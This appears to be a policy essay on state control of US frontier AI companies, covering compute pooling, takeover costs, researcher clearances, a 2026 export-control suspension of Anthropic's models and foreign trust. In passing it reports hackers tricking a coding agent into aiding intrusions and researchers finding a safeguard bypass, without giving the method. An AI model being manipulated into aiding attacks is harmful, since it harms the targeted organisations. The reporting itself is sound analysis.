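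Full state ownership has the least support. Majority state-owned firms in Europe did no more research than private ones and were more affected by elections, though no study has tested state ownership of a frontier AI company. The government could own one laboratory and leave its competitors private, which would limit the damage if that laboratory fell behind. Owning all of them would bring back monopoly, even if each kept its own name and managers, because one shareholder could make them all abandon the same idea.

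## Money, chips and researchers under state control

Training a frontier model takes chips, money and researchers, and a state project would have the easiest time gathering chips. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors each train separate models on separate chips, and a government that merged them could use all the chips to train one model. The merged project would explore fewer ideas, but that might be worth it if American AI advanced much faster.

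### Pooling the chips

Suppose five companies each have 100,000 chips and use 60,000 to serve customers, 30,000 for experiments and 10,000 to train their next model. A merged project could train a single model on 50,000 chips without turning away a customer or cancelling an experiment. To train on 200,000, it would have to give up all of the experiments or half of the customers.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how far an American project could go. Writing for Epoch AI, they measured training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run takes, and concluded that the government could manage about 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times the size of the run behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 500 times the largest run known when they wrote. They made several generous assumptions:

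- The project would get the same share of the economy as NASA did at the peak of Apollo, or $244 billion a year for three years.
- Chips would deliver 30% more computation per dollar each year.
- The project would use all its chips for a single run lasting 100 days.
- It would find up to 7.4 gigawatts of electricity in one region, more than New York City uses on average.

A second calculation, based on Nvidia's sales, indicated that the project could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) and a slightly larger training run. Berg and Ho thought that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply the power, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to have the project's orders filled first. They acknowledged that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips and that the government's purchases could raise prices.

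Companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips the companies own. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Training one model on all of them would have used about a sixteenth of the computing power that the 27 million in Berg and Ho's national run could supply in the same time. The first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The national run would use 2,000 times that threshold.

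Their date now looks out of reach, because the three years of spending were supposed to start in 2025. A project that began in January 2027 could not reach the target by December through new construction. Data centres that draw more than a gigawatt usually take years to build, according to Epoch AI, which expects Meta's Hyperion site to take four or five. Expanding a chip factory takes about two years. For its first couple of years, a national project would mostly have to take over chips that others were already using.

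Merging the frontier companies would not give the government 27 million chips either. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Much of the rest belongs to cloud providers and companies such as Meta that run AI in their own products. To reach Berg and Ho's figure, the government would have to commandeer machines that banks, hospitals and start-ups rent.

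Berg and Ho also considered a more modest project that merges existing compute without building more. They estimated that this would give the largest American developer four to five times as much compute as it would otherwise have. The biggest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so the merger would bring the next few models forward by about a year. This gain would come only once, and after that the project could grow only as fast as factories made new chips.

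### Whether more chips would mean faster progress

A year's head start in compute gives less than a year's lead in AI. Models improve much more slowly than their training compute grows, and some of the improvement comes from better methods, which researchers find by running many small experiments. A project that used most of its chips for one enormous training run would have fewer left for experiments that could improve the next one.

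Some of the work also has to happen in order. Before a very large training run, engineers train a series of smaller models to check that nothing will go wrong at full size, and each test has to finish before they can act on it. Extra chips shorten this process only up to a point. Berg and Ho suspect that this step-by-step testing helps explain why GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, took longer and needed more people than the company expected.

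Competing companies surely waste chips by running the same experiments in secret, as supporters of merging point out, but nobody knows in advance which of the repeats are useless. Two teams testing the same idea will often use different data and settings, and one may succeed where the other gave up. A single project could assign several teams to the same problem, as the Manhattan Project did, but it would then lose part of the saving that justified the merger.

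With five companies, the country's pace depends largely on the best-run one, whereas a national project's pace would depend on whichever managers it got. Google offers a mildly encouraging precedent. It merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and announced its first Gemini model that December. But those laboratories already had the same owner and could use the same chips. A national project would have to combine Google's own processors with Nvidia's, as well as the different software each company has written over many years.

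Suppose the merger brings a one-time gain of a year's progress but makes later progress 20% slower. For five years the country would be ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and after that it would be behind. Someone who expects superintelligence by 2030, as Aschenbrenner does, could reasonably accept that trade. It would look bad to anyone who expects AI to develop over decades, and worse if the merger caused six months of confusion.

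Forethought suggests a compromise in which a central project does only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. It would then share models close to the frontier with private companies, which would adapt them to particular uses and compete to sell them. This would keep the gain from pooling resources and preserve competition for customers. But a wrong technical choice in the first stage would still affect every company.

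Forethought also doubts that rising costs alone will force the companies to merge. If a frontier model brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the market and both still make money.

The most damaging way to enlarge a training run would be to take chips that are serving customers. Epoch AI found that demand for running models already appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to meet it. Moving chips to training would worsen the shortage, reduce the income that pays for new chips and slow the spread of AI through the economy. This might be acceptable for a few months in an emergency, but as a permanent policy it would make the economy less competitive in exchange for a larger model.

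### Public and private budgets

Only governments used to be able to pay for projects this large. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX now expect their combined capital spending to be up to $828 billion in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Some of that pays for warehouses and rockets, but most of the growth in spending is for AI.

| Spending | Approximate amount per year |
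|---|---|
| National project in Berg and Ho's estimate | $244 billion |
| Federal research and development, all subjects | $200 billion |
| Capital spending by the five companies, 2026 | Up to $828 billion |
| US defence, this fiscal year | $1 trillion |

The companies are spending more than three times what Berg and Ho envisioned for a national project, and about four times the whole federal research budget. Congress would have to nearly double defence spending to replace their investment. A state project would therefore bring little new money unless the government kept the private investment going, and a takeover puts that investment at risk.

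Private money also has weaknesses. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have promised to spend more than $3 trillion on data centres, leases and energy, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). These commitments may make it hard for the companies to cut back quickly. In the third quarter, all but Microsoft spent more cash than their operations brought in. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending.

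If investors lost confidence, US data centre construction could stop while China's continued. The government could then keep data centres going with loans or long-term purchases, as it has done for other industries in a crisis. This is a sensible reason to keep public money in reserve, but a weaker one for permanent state funding, because Congress approves most budgets one year at a time and often late, while a large data centre takes several years to build.

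### What a takeover would cost

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it seizes, including company shares, and courts usually take this to mean the market price. Congress would probably also have to authorise the purchase. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without Congress.

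Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of stock market trading on 19 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Buying the whole company at that price would cost the government about as much as 21 months of defence spending. Borrowing the money at 4.5% would cost $79 billion a year in interest. Shareholders might also demand the usual takeover premium, and a premium of 30% would raise the price to almost $2.3 trillion.

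The government would own a valuable asset, so the net cost would be much lower if the company kept its value. But a large part of that value depends on researchers and customers who can leave. Buying other AI developers would add to the cost. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is worth about $1.95 trillion. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, so the government would have to separate it from the rest of the business or buy all of Alphabet.

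Buying 51% of Anthropic's ordinary shares would cost about $890 billion and still would not give the government control of the company. According to *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026), one special share, held by a company the founders control, has 50.1% of the votes, and another lets a trust appoint a majority of the board. Neither special share has any claim on Anthropic's profits. A government with 51% of the ordinary shares would have only about a quarter of the votes, assuming those shares all vote equally.

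Porcaro suggests that the government could take only Anthropic's two special shares. Because these shares pay nothing, a court might price them far below the value of the company, though probably above zero, since control of Anthropic is worth something. The ordinary shareholders would sue, but Porcaro thinks their case might be surprisingly weak because Anthropic is legally allowed to put its public mission ahead of profit and has told investors so. He also warns that the method would be new and that judges might be sceptical. OpenAI could be vulnerable in a similar way, since a nonprofit with 26% of its stock appoints the entire board.

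If the government took control of an AI company cheaply, it would still take on the company's spending commitments. Anthropic has promised to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion within 12 months (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total nearer $800 billion and reports that the company had $131 billion in hand before it went public. The share sale raised about $80 billion more. Together, these sums cover around a quarter of the commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders and new shareholders, and few people would buy new shares in a company that the government had just seized at a discount. Taxpayers would have to make up the shortfall, which would cancel out much of what the government had saved on compensation.

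### Investors who expect a takeover

The threat of a takeover could reduce investment even if the government never carried it out. Suppose a share has a one-in-five chance of being worth $400 and is otherwise worth $25, so investors will pay $100 for it. If they expect the government to take the company for $200 a share just as it succeeds, they will pay only $60, and the company must sell two-thirds more shares to raise the same amount.

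A promise to pay the market price would help, but it might not be enough. Supporters of a takeover want the government to act when a company is close to superintelligence, possibly before outsiders know how close. In that case, the market price would not include the value of the breakthrough. Officials could also drive the price down beforehand by threatening the company. Under American law, valuers in land cases must generally ignore losses caused by the government's own plans, but it is unclear how a court would apply that rule to a frontier AI company.

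Investors have so far tolerated a good deal of government intervention. When export controls took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, Fortune (2026) quoted cloud analyst David Linthicum, who thought anyone betting on these companies should have expected it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's IPO filing listed its dispute with the Pentagon as a risk. The filing also mentioned possible "disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's views on safety, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. Anthropic still sold more shares than it had first planned, at $83 each, above its proposed range of $70 to $78.

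This is good evidence that release conditions and even a temporary shutdown do not deter investors who expect enormous profits. It is weaker evidence about how they would react to state ownership, because Trump had ruled out nationalisation less than two months before the sale, and Porcaro noticed that Anthropic's long list of risks did not seem to include it. A bill to nationalise the company that had a serious chance of passing would be a much harder test of investors' confidence.

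### Where the researchers come from

Most of the top AI researchers in the United States took their first degree abroad. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) describe a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among those working at American institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India.

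Newer data suggest that little has changed. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covers more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. Only 13% of them took their first degree in the United States, and 89% of that group stayed to work there. Since 34% of all the authors work in the United States, about one in three of those took their first degree there. China has become the larger employer, with 41% of the authors, up from 27% in 2022.

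A first degree is a rough guide to nationality, because it misses people who immigrated as children, and many foreign graduates have since become American citizens. Conference authors also include academics who will never work at a frontier company. But some of the industry's most expensive hires show the same pattern. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 of the researchers it named were immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*.

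Nationality matters because a secret project needs people with security clearances, which the government normally gives only to citizens. Permanent residents do not qualify. In exceptional cases, agencies give foreign specialists limited access to particular information. Naturalised citizens can apply for clearances, but investigators look closely at their relatives and friends abroad, and checks for the highest clearances often take many months. If half of the foreign-educated researchers have become citizens, a citizens-only rule would exclude about a third of the country's top researchers before any vetting began.

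Losing immigrant researchers would also make their American colleagues less productive. Pousada's *The Contribution of High-Skilled Immigrants to Innovation in the United States* found that immigrants are 16% of American inventors and wrote 23% of the patents. To measure their influence on other people, the study looked at inventors who died young and found that collaborators' work suffered more when the inventor was an immigrant than when the inventor was born in the United States. Including this influence, it attributes 32% of American innovation to immigrants. The study covers inventors in every field, so the figure for AI could be higher or lower.

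Many of the people excluded by a clearance rule would have to leave the country. Workers on the common H-1B visa usually have 60 days to find another employer after losing a job. If the government had merged all the frontier companies, there would be no American competitor to hire them, and China would want to recruit them. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers large research grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire foreigners, according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

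A project could avoid dismissing many of the researchers who lack clearances by keeping only part of its work secret. They could develop methods and test ordinary models, while cleared staff handled military uses and the weights of the most capable models. This division would be awkward, because researchers learn from working with the best model, but it would be far better than dismissing a third of them.

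### Pay

Most federal employees on the standard pay scale cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year. Frontier AI researchers often make several times that, mostly in shares, and a few make far more. In 2025 Sam Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although a Meta executive called this misleading.

The government could hire researchers through private contractors, which run most of its nuclear weapons laboratories and set their own salaries outside the federal pay scale. On many contracts, the government caps how much it will reimburse for each person's compensation. The cap was about $670,000 in 2025, with possible exceptions for scientists and engineers. That would satisfy many good engineers but not the people Meta was trying to hire. Congress could raise the cap, but members would have to defend paying a civil project's staff a hundred times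 what a general earns.

In a full takeover, the government would have to buy employees' shares along with everyone else's, which would make many employees rich at once and remove a strong reason to stay. A private buyer handles this by replacing their shares with new ones that they receive over several years. The government could promise delayed cash payments instead, but it would have nothing to offer with the same chance of a huge gain.

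### Who would leave

When OpenAI briefly dismissed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft, which was ready to hire them and had chips and money. If all the frontier companies were merged, American researchers would have to emigrate to find a comparable employer, so more of them would probably stay. Some might stay without enthusiasm, which is hard to detect and would hurt a project that depends on new ideas.

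Objections to military work have caused fewer departures. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Maven, the Pentagon's project for analysing drone footage, but about a dozen resigned. The protest led Google to let the contract end, so hardly anyone had to choose between their job and their principles, whereas a state takeover would force everyone to choose.

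The record of Chinese-born researchers is more reassuring than many people expected, and suggests that most people will put up with a lot before they move to another country. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had gone to China. During those years, the US government restricted student visas and prosecuted Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt racially profiled by the government.

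But a few departures can matter a lot. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in Beijing in 2023. Its Kimi models are now among the best open-weight models, and many American start-ups build on them. The United States may lose even more from researchers who never come than from those who leave. The share of Chinese-educated researchers who work in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which attributes the rise to better jobs in China and tighter American visa rules.

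Supporters of a national project reply that a sense of purpose can attract researchers when pay can't. During the Second World War, leading physicists moved to a remote mesa in New Mexico to work for modest salaries under military censorship. More recently, SpaceX and Anduril have attracted excellent engineers to government work. A project with the world's largest computer would appeal to anyone who wants to train the world's best model, and some researchers who worry about AI's dangers might prefer to work for an elected government.

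A strict nationality rule would also have excluded Enrico Fermi from the wartime bomb project, since he was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942. Admitting foreigners did carry a risk. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, but so did Theodore Hall, who was born in New York.

SpaceX and Anduril show that private companies can recruit for national security work, but they are weaker precedents for a takeover because their employees chose to join, own shares and can resign to work for a competitor. The physicists of 1942 also believed they were in a race with Nazi Germany. A similar emergency might persuade today's researchers to work under state control, but announcing a takeover in peacetime probably would not.

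AI may reduce the project's dependence on researchers. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its papers for investors, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI. If models take over most of the research, progress will depend less on whom an organisation can hire and more on how many chips it has. That would favour a government that can commandeer chips but struggles to recruit. Until then, a takeover that drove researchers away would slow the work of automating their research.

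## Government orders and foreign trust in American AI

Foreign customers help pay for the chips and researchers behind American AI. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's IPO documents. Opponents of state control argue that these customers will buy elsewhere if Washington can cut them off. Washington did so on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred every foreign national from using Anthropic's two newest models.

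### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept selling its older models.

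The order reached people inside the United States because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export, known as a deemed export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned that customers might also have to check whether any foreign employee or contractor could access the model through the company's software.

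On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations, all American, use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models four days later, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over when the foreign members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5.

Anthropic had to accept conditions. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to detect and address security risks. He reserved the right to require a licence again. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of misuse, and computing power for government tests. Trump's executive order of 2 June had only invited developers to share models early, but within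 a month Anthropic had committed to more than that.

Customers were also affected, because Anthropic added a safety filter that it says blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.

### The reason for the order

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that officials feared hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had described one way to do so. Anthropic replied that the bypass gave users only what they could already get from older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to every company, nobody could release a new frontier model.

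Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem small. Outsiders can't easily compare its account with the government's, because the order gave no specific details of the danger. Anthropic also says the government's own testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The quick reversal fits either account, since the risk may have been small from the start or the new filter may have fixed it.

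The general worry was reasonable. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent against about 30 organisations, and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. The hackers had tricked an ordinary commercial product into helping them, and they could do more damage with a more capable model. Governments have long restricted exports of weapons, encryption and advanced chips for similar reasons.

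But nationality is a poor way to tell spies from customers, because a hacker can lie about where he comes from and the rule will mostly stop customers who obey it, such as a bank in Toronto. The June order kept the models from hackers only because Anthropic switched them off for everyone.

### Why foreign buyers might leave

The argument that such orders will cost American companies their foreign markets has three premises:

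1. Foreign buyers care a great deal about predictable access to the AI they build into their work.
2. Orders made at officials' discretion make access to American models unpredictable.
3. Good substitutes exist that Washington cannot switch off.

Events in June strongly supported the second premise. Ten days after Trump's executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing, his government required a licence for two models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A foreign bank that keeps OpenAI as a backup for Anthropic is therefore protected if one company fails, but not if a decision in Washington affects both.

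Predictability matters more to some customers than to others. A law firm that used Fable 5 to draft contracts could go back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for 18 days without much trouble. A bank that had built its cyber defences around Fable 5 would be in a worse position. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to trace every system that might call on a frontier model and to record what they used instead. That work costs money even if the customer stays, and American customers had to do it too.

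### What allied governments said and did

Allied leaders quickly complained. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described the shutdown as "something that can happen with overreliance on certain models" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron called the US government's response "in some regards strictly nationalist" (Al Jazeera, in the Grenada Chronicle). The European Commission took the order as further proof that Europe needs technological autonomy (Jones, *US clampdown on Anthropic models sends EU sovereignty surge into overdrive*, 2026). AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes similar calls for autonomy from politicians who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal of Macron's party and Jordan Bardella of the French far right.

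These governments' actions suggest that they still wanted American models. Within a week of the order, Macron was leading talks among G7 countries on getting the most advanced models to "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The European Union had already spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. It received an offer in early June and lost access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A government with an equally good substitute would have had less reason to negotiate so hard.

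The clearest harm was to network defenders. Australian security agencies had gained access to a Mythos preview only two weeks before the order, and Information Age reported that they still had not regained it when Fable 5 returned. Even the National Security Agency lost the latest version for a time, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, complained that the controls restricted only "organizations that desperately need to test their systems and code". He sells to such organisations and was exaggerating, since the shutdown affected everybody. But defenders did lose access, whereas most of the other harms described in June were predictions. Nobody knows how many attacks the missing models would have prevented.

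It is harder to tell whether the order increased spending on national AI, because demand for it was already growing. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) described India, Japan and Canada moving towards greater domestic control of AI more than a year before the order, and France and the European Union promoting the French developer Mistral. Frazier thought the United States had begun to look unreliable under President Biden, whose administration wrote a rule that capped the number of advanced American chips most countries could buy. Isolating the effect of the June order would require comparing national AI budgets planned before it with those adopted afterwards. The public evidence from June consists mainly of speeches, so the effect on spending is unknown.

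Even a determined foreign government would struggle to replace America's frontier AI models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and the cost of the most advanced models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If costs tripled each year, a country that could just afford to compete today would need 27 times as much money in three years. They think most countries can realistically control how they run AI, what data it uses and what rules it follows, but cannot train models at the leaders' pace.

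### What customers did

The best available numbers come from Anthropic's investor documents. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) covers the first two quarters of 2026, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) covers the third.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over previous quarter | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | – | Not yet released |
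| April–June | $11.6 billion | 144% | On sale for three days, then withdrawn |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | 47% | On sale throughout |

Growth slowed after the order, but there are other likely reasons. Anthropic had just more than doubled its sales in three months, which would be hard to repeat. It also lost about $600 million to lower prices and contractual discounts between the second and third quarters, and GPT-5.6 went on general sale in July.

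These totals are worldwide, so a fairly large loss of foreign customers could go unnoticed in them. If a third of the second quarter's revenue still came from abroad, that was about $3.9 billion. If a tenth of that business left because of the order, Anthropic would lose roughly $400 million a quarter, less than it lost to price cuts, and its total revenue would still have risen by nearly half.

Some customers may also leave later. The Pentagon took about six months to move most of its classified work off Claude, and a company with a one-year contract might wait until it expires. But Fable 5 came back so quickly that many customers may have decided moving was not worth the trouble.

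Anthropic warned investors that similar government action could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But a company going public has to disclose its risks, so the warning is not evidence that customers left. In June, Deutsche Bank's Jim Reid thought the news would be bad for American technology firms if the restrictions were "more than a temporary blip", as Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reported, but the restrictions lasted less than three weeks.

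Investors seem to have recovered their confidence. After the government lifted the controls, the forecasting company FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion to $720 billion. Its middle estimate was near $1.1 trillion, and the stock market valued Anthropic well above that in November. This suggests investors did not expect Anthropic to lose its foreign business soon, though they may have expected American sales to make up for the loss.

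No public data show how many customers moved to Chinese or European models because of the order. It is therefore unproven either that American AI companies have already lost their foreign markets because of government control or that the order did no lasting damage.

### Whether the substitutes are good enough

The main alternatives that Washington cannot switch off are Chinese open-weight models. When Fable 5 returned, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that some of them rivalled Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had never stopped selling Opus 4.8, so a customer that had lost Fable 5 would have gained more independence from Washington by moving to a Chinese model, but not better AI.

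For the hardest work, the American models were clearly ahead. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, Moonshot's new open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
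| Completed the whole attack | 1 attempt in 10 | 6 or 7 attempts in 10 |
| Most severe kind of attack achieved on 41 recent browser flaws | 0 | 20 on average |

The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Foreign customers would not get that version, so the practical difference is smaller than the one in the table. The tests also measure skill at breaking into computers, which matters to a security team but hardly to a company that wants AI to answer customers' emails.

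The third premise is therefore more accurate for ordinary office work than for advanced cyber defence. This hurts American companies if most of their foreign revenue comes from office work. Washington's influence over allied security agencies is less at risk, because those agencies have the most to lose by leaving.

An open-weight model doesn't make a country fully independent either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips, and running the model would take more. Many countries would have to buy those chips from American companies, and Washington controls their export too. Moonshot could also stop publishing new models. But a copy that a customer has already downloaded will keep working whatever Moonshot, Beijing or Washington decides, and no American company can currently promise that about its best models.

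### The American AI Exports Program

The June order also conflicted with the government's own trade policy. In July 2025 Trump created the American AI Exports Program, which packages American chips, data centres, software and models into complete systems for other countries. The program is meant to get allies to run their economies on American AI instead of Chinese AI. The chosen companies receive faster reviews of export licences, priority for federal credit and help from American diplomats, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*.

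A country that accepts the offer will depend on American suppliers for years, because data centres are expensive and replacing the software takes time. It therefore has to trust that the models will remain available. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the willingness to remove the best models "arbitrarily and abruptly" showed that officials no longer cared about the programme's strategy. A technology industry source expected foreign customers to now find it harder to commit to American AI.

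The White House defended the order as an attempt to balance innovation with national security. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, thought that the order might be a one-off and that the benefits of joining the programme remained. Applications closed on 30 June, the same day the Commerce Department lifted the controls. The number and quality of applications would help show how companies reacted, although American exporters might be keen to join even if their foreign customers had doubts.

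Some officials may see other countries' dependence on American AI as an advantage. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the administration was using access to frontier AI to gain influence and criticising Europe for not having a stronger AI industry. Threatening to withdraw a model can win concessions from a country that relies on it. But each threat also gives that country a reason to rely on it less. If Europe did build a stronger industry, American companies would have another competitor.

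Foreign buyers might also stop seeing much political difference between American and Chinese suppliers. France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a council on AI and digital policy, compared the American government's approach in June with China's, because in both countries the state asserts control over AI companies. An American seller can still offer a better model, but it has a weaker argument that American technology is safer to depend on.

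### Control with and without settled rules

Chatham House objected mainly to the government's unpredictability, and the order supports that criticism. The government gave Anthropic no notice and no detailed reasons. it-daily's *After Claude Fable 5 Ban* reports that the order relied on a classification from the Biden administration's January 2025 AI Diffusion framework, although Trump's Commerce Department had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that framework. Even a foreign company that followed American policy closely could not have predicted the shutdown.

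The order's timing added to the harm to foreign trust. When the government withdraws a model after launch, foreign customers lose something their own systems may already depend on, whereas if it blocks the launch, they lose something they were hoping to buy. A test before release would therefore do less harm to foreign trust than a sudden recall, even if it delayed every model by a month.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that requires a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Such a law could publish the tests a model must pass and set a deadline for officials to decide. It could also give customers time to switch, except in an emergency. Woodward and Rogoyski would add negotiated guarantees of access for other countries. An ally's security agency could then keep access to a dangerous model under agreed conditions when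 ordinary foreign customers lose it.

The bills before Congress would do part of this. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, when refusal does foreign customers the least harm. The SAFE AI Act's emergency halting orders would leave some risk that these customers suddenly lose access. That risk seems acceptable, since a government that discovers a serious danger after launch has to be able to act.

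Settled rules would not remove the whole problem, as the American satellite industry found. In 1999, after two American companies helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of controlled weapons. The rule was public, and some buyers used their advance knowledge of it to avoid American suppliers. European manufacturers began to advertise satellites without the controlled American parts. American firms lost sales, though other things also hurt them, including the collapse of many telecommunications companies around 2001. Congress allowed looser controls in 2013.

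Foreign buyers also care about who might control a company in the future. Australia barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018 over fears that Beijing could direct it, although Huawei says its employees own it. Many countries with fewer security concerns, or less money, kept buying its equipment. Foreign buyers could split in a similar way over American AI companies if the government owned them. A foreign ministry would then have to consider whether its questions to a model might reach American intelligence, and a law on model releases would not ease that fear.

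The harm to cyber defenders, and the shock to companies that had just started using Fable 5, came mostly from a lack of settled rules. The government could have tested the model further before launch, exempted trusted allies and given Anthropic its reasons. The desire for AI that Washington cannot switch off comes from the government's power to cut off access, and it was growing before June. Good rules could keep most customers who want American AI but fear sudden disruption. They would do less to reassure a foreign government that thinks the United States might one day use that power against it.

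## How China directs its AI companies

Beijing has less control over China's AI companies than either side of the American debate over state control claims. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba are not state-owned, they compete for customers, chips and staff, and there is no public sign of a plan to merge them. Supporters of state control say that the United States needs the power to command its AI companies because China can command its own. Opponents such as NetChoice say that copying China would give up the American advantage.

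Beijing mostly relies on state steering, directing private companies through plans, procurement, permits and resource allocation without owning them. The Cairo Review argues that a government with so many ways to influence a company has less need to seize it.

### Permission to launch

A company needs official approval to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, set this requirement with six other agencies in the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator, and their output must uphold "core socialist values". By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

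A technical standard from 2024 sets the requirements for passing. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion of state power to breaches of business secrets, and the model must answer at least 90% of a sample acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those on a list it should answer. The second list includes questions about China's political system, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics at all.

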